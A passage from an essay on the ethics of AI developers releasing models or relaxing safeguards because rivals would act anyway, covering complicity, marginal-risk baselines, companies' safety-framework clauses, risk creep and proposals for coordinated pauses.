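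Julia Nefsky tries to explain how an act can matter without making a difference. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she distinguishes contributions that help bring about an outcome from superfluous ones. Applied to harm, this suggests that a developer contributes to an attack if it releases its model while it is still uncertain whether attackers will get what they need, even if a rival's release later turns out to have been enough. Once attackers have plenty of equivalent models, another adds nothing. James Fanciullo disputes Nefsky's solution in *What Is the Point of Helping?*. It is also hard to say why help should matter morally if the outcome would certainly have been the same without it.

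It may also be wrong to take part in harm whether or not one's part is needed. The philosopher Christopher Kutz defended this view in *Complicity* (2000), using the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference to the firestorm, but Kutz held that the crews shared responsibility because they intentionally did their part in a joint attack. Wieland and van Oeveren note in *Participation and Superfluity* (2020) that philosophers have offered similar reasons for boycotting sweatshop goods even when a boycott wouldn't help.

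Rival developers have no joint project of this kind, and they don't intend to help attackers. Complicity is therefore a better argument against working for a reckless company than against releasing a model because a competitor has released one. The blog post *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) raises a more general doubt. It discusses Alvin Goldman's view that voters for a winning party deserve credit for its victory even if it had votes to spare. It accepts that each vote contributed but questions whether an unnecessary contribution matters morally.

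### How the law treats joint causes

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. Applied strictly, this test would let both X and Y go free. Some legal systems therefore make exceptions, and Sophie Williams and colleagues use a hypothetical asbestos case to show how these might affect AI companies. A man works at five asbestos mines during his career, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to give him mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can correctly say that he would have fallen ill even if it had taken precautions, but in some jurisdictions courts would hold them all liable.

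Parfit's rule is harder to apply to this case than to the two shots. Four of the five mines would have had to protect the man to save him, and any four would have been enough, so there is no single smallest group to blame. Parfit acknowledged that his rule needed an addition for such cases. A court can avoid the problem by holding all five companies responsible.

The principle predates the asbestos cases. In 1927 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held a railway liable for the whole loss when a fire it had started merged with another and burned a man's timber, even though either fire alone would have destroyed the timber. Otherwise two careless people could each escape liability by blaming the other, and the victim would get nothing, though he could have recovered everything if only one of them had been careless.

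The asbestos analogy fits best when several models contribute to the same harm, such as when someone uses more than one to make sexual images of a person without consent. If an attacker uses only A's model, B hasn't caused that attack, however poor B's safeguards were. A would struggle to defend itself by saying the attacker could have used B's model instead. But the victim would still have to show that A was at fault, and might have to persuade the court that A should answer for a crime someone else chose to commit.

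Williams and colleagues point out that a company may be in a particularly weak position if it recognises a danger, introduces a safeguard and then relaxes it because of a competitor. The company can hardly claim afterwards that the danger was unforeseeable.

### "Better us than them"

The older chemist tells George that the job will exist anyway, but he also wants to keep a more zealous man out of it. This second reason assumes that George would make a difference, and if that is true, the problem of the two shots doesn't arise. The argument that going ahead makes no difference can at most show that it is permissible, while "better us than them" could make it a duty.

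Anthropic's bet on being among the leading developers makes the most sense if powerful AI is coming regardless. Suppose four companies are certain to build it, and a group of people who worry more about misuse could start a fifth. If the group stays out, it might avoid responsibility for the harm, but everyone else would be left with the four less careful companies. The group may also have to study the dangers using older or weaker models, and it could only advise the people making the decisions. As a leading developer, it could test safeguards on the most capable models and share what worked. Some customers would use its product instead of a less guarded one. It could also show legislators that a company can take a precaution and still make money.

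There is some evidence of this kind of influence. Anthropic published its first safety framework, a policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, in September 2023. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such frameworks by October 2025. Some of the others may have copied Anthropic, but governments had also pressed for these policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish them.

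A safer product has limited benefit against misuse, because attackers can choose another company's. The argument therefore depends mainly on research and on influence over other companies and the law. The comparison with George is also imperfect, because he would improve matters by working slowly, while a company that wants influence at the frontier has to work about as fast as its rivals.

One objection is that every new company can make the same argument. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build powerful AI first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023 and presented its approach as safer. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. At most one of these companies can be the most careful, and there are now five to worry about instead of one.

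A defender can reply that an argument any company could make may still be true of one of them. Outsiders can check by comparing safeguards, testing models and seeing whether a company sticks to a precaution that costs it money. By that standard, xAI's claim looked weak after people used Grok to make sexualised images of strangers, while Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview counts in its favour. But these checks work only after a company has entered the race, when the company is already difficult to remove.

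A new competitor may also make everyone hurry. Suppose dangerous models will arrive in 20 months and society will have good defences against them in 40, leaving 20 months of exposure. A careful newcomer reduces the harm done each month by 5%, but the extra competition makes the models arrive two months sooner. Exposure then lasts 22 months, and the total harm rises by 4.5%. The newcomer would have to reduce the monthly harm by about 9% to keep the total unchanged. If its staff and investors would otherwise have joined the other companies, though, its arrival might speed up development very little.

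The hardest objection to answer concerns who starts such a company. *Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that the leaders of AI companies are a selected group, because people who took the dangers most seriously in 2015 didn't found OpenAI. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to starting a company as well as to releasing a model. If ten groups each consider founding a "safer" company that would in fact do harm, and each has a 16% chance of misjudging this (the figure in Bostrom and colleagues' example), the chance that at least one goes ahead is 82%. The founders' sincerity would therefore be no evidence that they were right.

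A company can partly answer this by letting people with no stake in it judge its claims and stating in advance what would make it stop. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests another test of sincerity. Anyone who truly thinks it would be terrible for either side to build the technology should at least raise the possibility of a treaty. By this test, Amodei's public case for a slower pace makes Anthropic's position somewhat more credible.

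The captives begged Jim to accept the captain's offer, but the public has never asked an AI company to take risks on its behalf. A company that believes it is choosing the lesser evil for everyone could at least find out whether people agree.

### Employees and arms dealers

The philosopher William MacAskill applied replaceability to careers in a 2014 paper. He argued that people who want to do good may achieve more by taking a well-paid job, even in a morally controversial industry, and donating much of their pay than by working for a charity. If they turned the job down, someone else would take it and probably donate less. An employee of an AI company could defend his job in the same way, or argue, like the older chemist, that he is more careful than his replacement would be.

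Replacement is rarely complete, though. When one person refuses to work in an industry, employers have to offer slightly higher pay to attract someone else, and at higher pay they hire slightly fewer people. In a simple model of the labour market, the share of a job that disappears is

d/(d + s),

where d is the percentage by which employers cut hiring when pay rises by 1%, and s is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows. If both are 1, each refusal removes half a job on average. If willing workers are scarce and s is only 0.25, it removes 80% of one.

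This makes the excuse more convincing for a junior programmer than for a leading researcher. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, which would make little sense if someone equally good were available for an ordinary salary. The employees with the most influence over what a company can build can therefore least plausibly say that it would carry on the same without them. But a researcher who is hard to replace may also be unusually useful on the company's safety team.

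Governments use the same argument about weapons. One of Glover's examples was the defence of British arms sales to apartheid South Africa. For years South Africa could indeed buy elsewhere, and France sold it fighter jets. But in November 1977 the United Nations Security Council made an arms embargo mandatory, and France cancelled the delivery of submarines and warships it had been building for South Africa. Some arms still got through, and South Africa expanded its own arms industry, but France was no longer a ready substitute. Whether another supplier will step in can depend on what governments have agreed, so a country that relies on this excuse should also support efforts to stop other suppliers from stepping in.

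The excuse that others will go ahead anyway may be better for AI models than for weapons. A second shipment of rifles can arm a second group of soldiers, but anyone can copy a published model as often as they like, so a second model with the same abilities may give attackers nothing new. On the other hand, an arms dealer can stop supplying spare parts and ammunition, while a developer cannot cut off people who have already downloaded its model.

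### When does each argument succeed?

The argument that "it makes no difference" succeeds, at least for people who judge acts by their consequences, if malicious users will have an equally useful and unguarded model just as soon and as easily anyway, and the developer couldn't have prevented this by its example or by persuading its rivals. Parfit would add that the developer must be willing to hold back if the others did. OpenAI could have made a fairly good case on these grounds for releasing Voice Engine in March 2024, when ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning with weak checks for over a year. Anthropic couldn't have done so for releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards in April 2026, because an open-weight model probably took about seven months to match it. The argument also requires near-certainty, which is easiest to reach after a rival has released its model, but developers mostly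 use the argument before then.

The "better us than them" argument is stronger if the rival's model would be more harmful than the company's. But it holds only if the company really is more careful, and if its safety research and influence prevent more harm than its products and the extra competition cause. Both conditions have to remain true as the company grows and has more to lose by holding back.

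Whether an employee should stay depends largely on how many other people could do the job and what else he might do with his time. If he is easy to replace and the company is careful, utilitarians will see little harm in his staying. Williams would still let him refuse, just as George's opposition to the research is a good enough reason to turn the job down, even if the laboratory quickly hires someone else.

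## Should a developer lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker?

Several leading developers' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, because malicious users could go to the rival instead. The developers justify this in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, so the justification depends heavily on the baseline they choose.

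Suppose that after a developer released its new model, there would be 200 successful attacks of some kind each year. The table uses invented figures to show how many of them would count as marginal risk under four baselines.

| Baseline | Attacks a year under the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 100 | 100 |
| The best models of 2023 | 120 | 80 |
| The developer's own last model | 160 | 40 |
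| Rivals' current models | 195 | 5 |

All four comparisons give correct answers, but to different questions. Comparing with no AI, or with a fixed past year, shows how much more dangerous AI has made the world. Comparing with the developer's last model shows whether an upgrade makes things worse. Comparing with rivals' models shows what would change if this developer alone held back. A developer that wants to release its model will prefer the comparison with rivals.

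Marginal risk is worth considering because catastrophes are rare, so nobody can say with much confidence how likely a given model is to cause one, whereas testers can often find out whether it helps people more than a search engine does. Regulators in other industries also make comparisons, but usually to raise standards. In European transport, for example, a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because a competitor had caused more deaths.

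The comparison with aviation is slightly unfair to AI developers, though, because attackers can switch to another company's model. So it makes some sense for a developer to compare its safeguards with a rival's when the risk is misuse, but very little when the risk is accidents.

### From open models to gpt-oss

Marginal risk became a central idea in the debate about open-weight models. People who wanted to restrict these models often pointed out that the models could give dangerous advice, without checking whether a malicious user could get the same advice elsewhere. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues objected to this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed that researchers describe a specific threat, estimate the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and then assess how much risk open models add and how hard that added risk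 would be to defend against. They found that the existing research on most kinds of misuse was too thin to show whether the marginal risk was large or small.

They used existing technology, including closed models and web search, as their baseline, and asked whether to restrict a whole class of models. A company deciding about its own model can use the same method, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can retrain a downloaded model, so testing it only in the form in which it would be released would have revealed little. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they tried to do what a capable attacker would do, by training the larger model to be as good as they could make it at hacking and at the biology relevant to weapons.

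The resulting model did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the level of danger that requires its stronger safeguards. It might have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available in other companies' open-weight models, but it did not add much. Both findings contributed to the decision to release.

This was a fairly good use of marginal risk. The rival models were already on people's computers, so nobody could withdraw them, and OpenAI could test them directly. The comparison with o3 also gave it a reason for releasing gpt-oss that didn't depend on rivals. But OpenAI could test only the training methods it had in 2025, and better methods might later make the same model more capable. Once released, gpt-oss also became part of the baseline for the next company's release.

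### What the safety frameworks allow

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compared their models' risks with those of competitors. The table gives the positions of five of the six at that time. Anthropic, the sixth, has since rewritten its policy. xAI had a framework but was not one of the six.

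| Developer | Comparison in its framework | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, on certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | It may protect its own model less strictly against theft |
| Meta | Whether a catastrophe could happen without "this particular model" | If it could, the model does not reach Meta's "critical" level |
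| Microsoft | Tools and information already available, including open-weight models | It may judge a model less dangerous |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search | It may judge a model less dangerous |

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Its framework ranks dangerous capabilities as High or, above that, Critical. Before relaxing anything, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another leading developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then meet four conditions:

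- It judges that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
- It shares information to support its claim.

When OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025, its summary said that the company "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. The conditions answer part of the criticism, since a company that has to announce and defend a change will probably make fewer changes than one that can act quietly.

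OpenAI is now revising the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the revision began after the company's Astra model came close to the Critical level for hacking, and that new monitoring required about 20% more computing power. A rival that skips such monitoring can run its models more cheaply, and that kind of pressure makes these clauses tempting. Even so, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI classified the model as its first at the Critical level and said that it needed stronger safeguards.

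Google DeepMind has moved slightly away from tying its safeguards to those of its rivals. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but still held that some precautions benefit society much less unless the whole industry takes them.

Meta's test has the odd result that if two companies have models that could each enable the same catastrophe, neither model is critical, because the catastrophe could happen through the other. X and Y could each offer the same excuse in Parfit's example of the two shots. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, and the company may read it less literally.

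Most AI companies' safety frameworks are worded so loosely that a company could do nearly anything and still comply. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

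### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, made a very narrow exception for reckless rivals. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It might loosen these restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a malicious developer was advancing so carelessly that a global catastrophe was close and AI could help prevent it. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments.

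In October 2024 Anthropic used a footnote to broaden the exception. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

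Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer implies that Anthropic will pause alone. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective-action problem. If one developer paused and others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

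Anthropic (2026) also described what had gone wrong with the old policy when it announced the change. The company had expected its thresholds to provide clear warnings that would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Even a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model.

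Some of Anthropic's commitments remained unconditional. It still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters, vetting of trusted users, and security against theft. It also promises to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But it moved protection against theft by well-resourced states to its recommendations for the industry.

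Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy started from strong future safeguards, which the company could drop if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic adds stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists the company's conditional commitments in an appendix. These are promises to take a precaution only if competitors take it too or in similar circumstances.

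| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
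| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The promises to delay cover the two easiest situations, when nobody else is close or everybody close is careful. They don't cover a close race with one careless competitor, the situation that worries most people. The requirement that every relevant competitor be careful is also hard to meet. If there were four and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 41% chance that all four met it.

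These promises also have little to do with most misuse. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. A model could be very useful to criminals long before that. The policy has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons but none for hacking, so Anthropic went beyond those thresholds when it withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. Five days before announcing that decision, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

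Anthropic can still cite marginal risk to justify going ahead, but it must now disclose its reasoning. If it judges that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, and it proceeds partly because rivals would create that risk anyway, it must publish what it knows about those rivals, how the comparison affected its decision, what good the decision will do, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect its public mission. Anthropic has also promised to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small.

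### The dispute over version 3.0

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Some recalled employees telling them that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to abandon it. People had decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it partly on that basis. The critics argued that a commitment the company can withdraw as soon as it becomes hard to keep was never a commitment, and they see no reason to rely on the new ones. They also objected to the claim that a careful developer must not fall behind careless ones, arguing that a company stops being the careful one if it moves as fast as its least careful rival.

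Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it. He said such policies were meant to make companies build safeguards and to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim. He thought the policy had worked well where its goals were ambitious but achievable. Making Anthropic's models hard to trick into helping with biological weapons took work from many departments, and he doubted they would have done it without the policy. But he thought that meeting a later goal, protecting a model against hostile states within about two years, would have required pausing development, perhaps for years, or something close to it.

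Karnofsky also thought that rigid thresholds distorted the company's judgement. If admitting that a model was dangerous would force Anthropic to stop, its staff had a reason to argue that it wasn't. He accepted that pausing unilaterally might be right in some circumstances but didn't think anyone could specify them reliably in advance. He conceded that the original policy had sounded too much like a unilateral promise.

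He doesn't think the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, those companies are in the deadlock described earlier, and Anthropic could not win their cooperation by going first. But other companies may be in an assurance game, and for them the change could do real damage. When a company known for its caution announces that it can't promise to hold back alone, its rivals have less reason to trust that it will.

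Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and later use the footnote to escape it, which would give it a reason to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its models. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They valued the risk reports, which also cover models Anthropic uses only internally, and noted that the company hadn't weakened any existing safeguard.

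They were still concerned that Anthropic sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress. They expected a report admitting to an unacceptable risk to alarm people much less than a pause would, and they worried that other companies might copy the weaker promises without copying the reports. They also argued that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the collective-action problem, it should campaign for regulation harder than it has.

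The critics and Karnofsky are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic may have been right to drop a promise it wasn't going to keep, and its critics may also be right to trust it less because it benefited from that promise for more than two years. Its decision about Mythos Preview six weeks later is some evidence that it will still take costly precautions it hasn't promised. But that decision concerned release, and the company kept developing more capable models.

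### Three checks before relaxing

A developer that wants to lower its safeguards without adding to misuse has to establish three things, according to Williams and colleagues:

1. The rival's model really is as dangerous as its own.
2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Developers struggle to judge even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it couldn't tell whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Judging a rival's model is usually harder, since the rival chooses which results to publish. For example, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 on CyberGym but fell far behind it on ExploitBench. A developer that looked only at CyberGym might have concluded that a model as dangerous as Mythos 5 was about to become freely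 available, and that its own restrictions no longer achieved much.

Outsiders can see only some of a rival's safeguards. A tester can count how often a model refuses, but can't see whether the company later reviews suspicious accounts or reports them to the police. Companies may keep such measures secret so that attackers can't plan around them. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, and neither may have a good way to measure how well its own methods work. Companies can learn more by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but few are likely to give a competitor much access if it might use the results to justify weaker safeguards.

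The effect on total risk is the hardest to establish, because it depends on how readily malicious users would switch to the rival's model. In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be misusers, a developer that dropped its safeguards under a competitor clause would have raised the number of cases by 43%, even though an unguarded rival was already available. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards only if the increase in risk isn't "meaningful", and Anthropic's old footnote assumed the increase would be "small", but neither company gave a number.

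Some safeguards also prevent harms that don't involve malicious users. A filter that blocks instructions for poisoning someone may also protect a suicidal user. This kind of harm grows with the number of people who use unfiltered models, so a second unfiltered model would add to it even if every poisoner had already switched to the first.

If a company were 90% likely to be right on each of the three checks, and its mistakes were independent, it would be right on all three only 73% of the time. It is also likely to err towards relaxing its safeguards, because its staff know how much work went into them and what they cost in lost sales, and may underrate a competitor's.

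The first two checks are much easier when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone can download and test it, and it has no hidden monitoring that testers could miss. AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to settling both checks for hacking, because the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 and refused nothing. But a company would still have to show that criminals who now use its own hosted model would switch to Kimi, and attackers have continued to use guarded models when open ones were available. The tests also couldn't justify weaker safeguards on a more dangerous model, such as OpenAI's Astra. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level, which means GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached that level even though it was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at writing exploits. Kimi is therefore probably less capable than Astra.

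### How small increases add up

Even if every company passes all three checks and no single action adds more than a little to the current risk, the total can still rise a lot. If five companies each add 2% to the current risk every quarter, the risk after one quarter is 1.02⁵, or 1.10 times what it was. After two years they have taken 40 such steps, and the risk is 1.02⁴⁰, or 2.2 times its original level.

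The table compares this with a fixed baseline that limits each company's total added risk to 2% of the original risk, however many models it releases.

| Time | Risk when each step is compared with current risk | Risk with a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 quarter | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 year | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| 2 years | 2.21 | 1.10 |
| 3 years | 3.28 | 1.10 |

With ten companies instead of five, the moving baseline would allow the risk to reach 4.9 times its original level after two years. A company that wanted to add 6% could also evade a 2% limit by making three smaller releases. To prevent this, a rule would have to limit how much each company may add in a year and account for the number of companies.

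The 2% is invented, and nobody has measured whether risk has grown in this way. Better defences could also lower total risk even as each model added to it. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all six companies with competitor comparisons, has recognised the problem, calling it "risk creep" and describing the choice of baseline as an open question.

Standards can also fall suddenly. Suppose it costs an attacker $5,000 to misuse one company's model and $4,000 to misuse another's. A third company then releases an equally capable model that costs only $500 to misuse. The two careful companies invoke their competitor clauses and weaken their safeguards until misuse costs $600 and $550. Both are still more protective than the newcomer, as OpenAI's condition requires. Then the newcomer has a scandal and improves its safeguards until misuse costs $3,000. An attacker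 can now pay $550 to misuse a careful company's weakened model, instead of $3,000, until that company restores its safeguards.

A company that had kept its safeguards would have prevented little misuse while the newcomer's model was on the market, but its safeguards would already have been in place when the newcomer strengthened its own. A developer therefore has a reason to keep safeguards that seem pointless today, especially if the rival hosts its model and can still correct it.

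### Is marginal risk the wrong idea altogether?

Some critics think companies shouldn't consider marginal risk at all when people's lives are at stake. If a laboratory handled dangerous viruses so carelessly that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, nobody would call its conduct acceptable because another laboratory was equally careless. On this view, marginal risk is a scientific-sounding version of the excuse that everyone else is doing it, and it distracts companies from agreeing that nobody should take such risks.

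The example is persuasive partly because each laboratory can start a pandemic by itself, so the second nearly doubles the danger. Biologists sometimes reason about marginal risk when several laboratories already work with a virus, as Williams and colleagues note, but they do so under strict regulation. A second AI model with the same abilities as the first may also nearly double the risk, or it may add hardly any, depending on how likely it is that the first would have been enough for a malicious user.

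Suppose three companies might each release a model that makes a particular attack possible, and the attacker needs only one. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, independently, the third company raises the probability of an attack from 2.0% to 3.0%, so it contributes about a third of the total. If each has an 80% chance, the third raises the probability only from 96% to 99.2%, because the other two already make an attack very likely. A company's case for weakening its safeguards, if based on marginal risk, therefore gets stronger as its rivals' safeguards get weaker.

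Defenders of the companies reply that this misses the real argument, because few people at a safety-minded developer justify their work by saying it adds only a little harm. They think their presence makes a good outcome more likely. This is the "better us than them" argument, which has to meet its own conditions. Although the reply is fair on behalf of the people who built the company, it is a poor defence of a clause that lets the company become less careful.

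The critics are right that a calculation of marginal risk takes everyone else's behaviour as given. A company can use it to estimate what its own release would change in the short term, but not whether it could persuade its rivals to behave differently. Yet refusing to make such comparisons would also do harm. If every attacker already has a better model, a hospital may gain nothing from a restriction that stops its security staff from using a guarded model to look for flaws.

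### Fixed baselines and the EU Code of Practice

A fixed baseline prevents risk creep, but the limit should apply to each company's own contribution rather than to the total risk. If a regulator or an agreement capped the total at 10% above its original level, one reckless company could use up the whole allowance, and the careful companies would have to withdraw their models while the reckless one carried on. Under an individual limit, each company asks what its model would add in a world with only the models of 2023, so its rivals' later releases don't change the answer. Anthropic has used 2023 as its baseline for judging how dangerous a model would be without safeguards.

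The Frontier Model Forum objects that fixed standards could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker ones, and that companies may not be able to keep to them without industry-wide standards. It suggests that developers could instead commit to being at least as strict as the industry is now and share enough information for others to do the same. This might stop deliberate cuts, but it wouldn't require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous.

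Developers can follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code separates security, which includes protecting a model against theft, from safety, which includes refusals and filters. Williams and colleagues conclude that a company is apparently allowed to compare its model with open-weight ones when deciding how much security it needs, but that it is less clear whether it can do the same for safety. Under the Code, companies should also go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, which suggests an absolute standard.

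The Code's distinction makes sense for misuse. A thief gains very little by stealing a model that is worse than one he can download, so expensive protection against theft would prevent almost no misuse. But refusals, filters and monitoring on a popular hosted model can still stop people who never switch to a rival's model, and help the company catch some of them.

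## Can developers agree to hold back together?

A developer could try to agree with its rivals that they will all hold back, instead of matching a rival's weaker safeguards. Such an agreement will change developers' behaviour only if it has a clear trigger, a way for members to check on one another, a penalty for cheating, and enough members.

A joint agreement needs a more accurate trigger than a company would set for itself, because one company's alarm stops all the others. Suppose five companies each test four harmless models a year, and every test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A company acting alone would stop needlessly about once every five years, but under the agreement all five would stop needlessly about once a year.

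How heavy the penalty must be depends on how well members can check on one another. In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, a company that broke a mutual promise to hold back gained $100 million. If a breach comes to light with probability p, a penalty F deters it only if

p × F > $100 million,

so a one-in-four chance of discovery calls for a penalty of more than $400 million. In an assurance game, good inspections may be enough without any penalty.

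Membership matters especially for misuse, because attackers can go to any capable developer that hasn't signed.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most developed scheme. A developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to create biological weapons. If the model fails, the developer stops training it, doesn't release it, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and publishes no related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Everyone resumes only after adding adequate precautions. To be able to restrict access, developers would also have to stop publishing the parameters of their most capable models.

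Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who checks and who punishes.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | What happens to a cheat | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders they choose | Whistleblowers and the public | Bad publicity | Whoever feels the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers | A penalty set by contract | Companies that sign |
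| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all members | The auditor | Whatever the contracts with the auditor provide | Companies that sign |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | Fines | Every developer the law reaches |

None of these schemes fully specifies what would trigger a pause. Alaga and Schuett leave open how badly a model must do on an evaluation to fail, and how similar another model must be before its developer has to pause too. Companies could therefore sign an agreement and then disagree about whether it applied to them.

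Voluntary pausing is the weakest version of the scheme, because a developer can choose tests that its model will pass and because public pressure fades. The scheme's designers would prefer any of the other versions. They do cite support for the principle of pausing. In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

A contract adds a penalty for breaking the agreement, but courts rarely force a company to keep a promise if it can pay damages instead. A company expecting to earn $1 billion from a model would pay a $300 million penalty to release it. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue.

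They think a mutual auditor is the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept. All members face the same tests, and nobody has to take a competitor's word for the results. The auditor still has to check that the model it tested is the one the company sells, which wasn't the case with GPT-4. Members would also be giving one organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars. Only a legal requirement covers companies that would never sign, but passing a law takes time and companies may lobby to weaken it.

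Companies could also abuse a pause. The leader might raise a false alarm to hold its competitors back, or a company that has fallen behind might do so to catch up. If research on better training methods continues during the pause, the first models trained afterwards could be suddenly much more capable than earlier ones.

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought people were too worried about China catching up during a pause. One of their reasons was that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared trouble with the Communist Party. That reason is weaker now that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking in British government tests. An agreement between American companies would therefore leave out a developer whose model attackers could readily use.

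### From Anthropic's offer to OpenAI's limits

In June 2026 Anthropic said publicly that it would probably join a coordinated pause. An essay from its Anthropic Institute warned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It wanted several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Like the conditional commitments in its safety framework, this offer doesn't require Anthropic to give anything up until the others accept.

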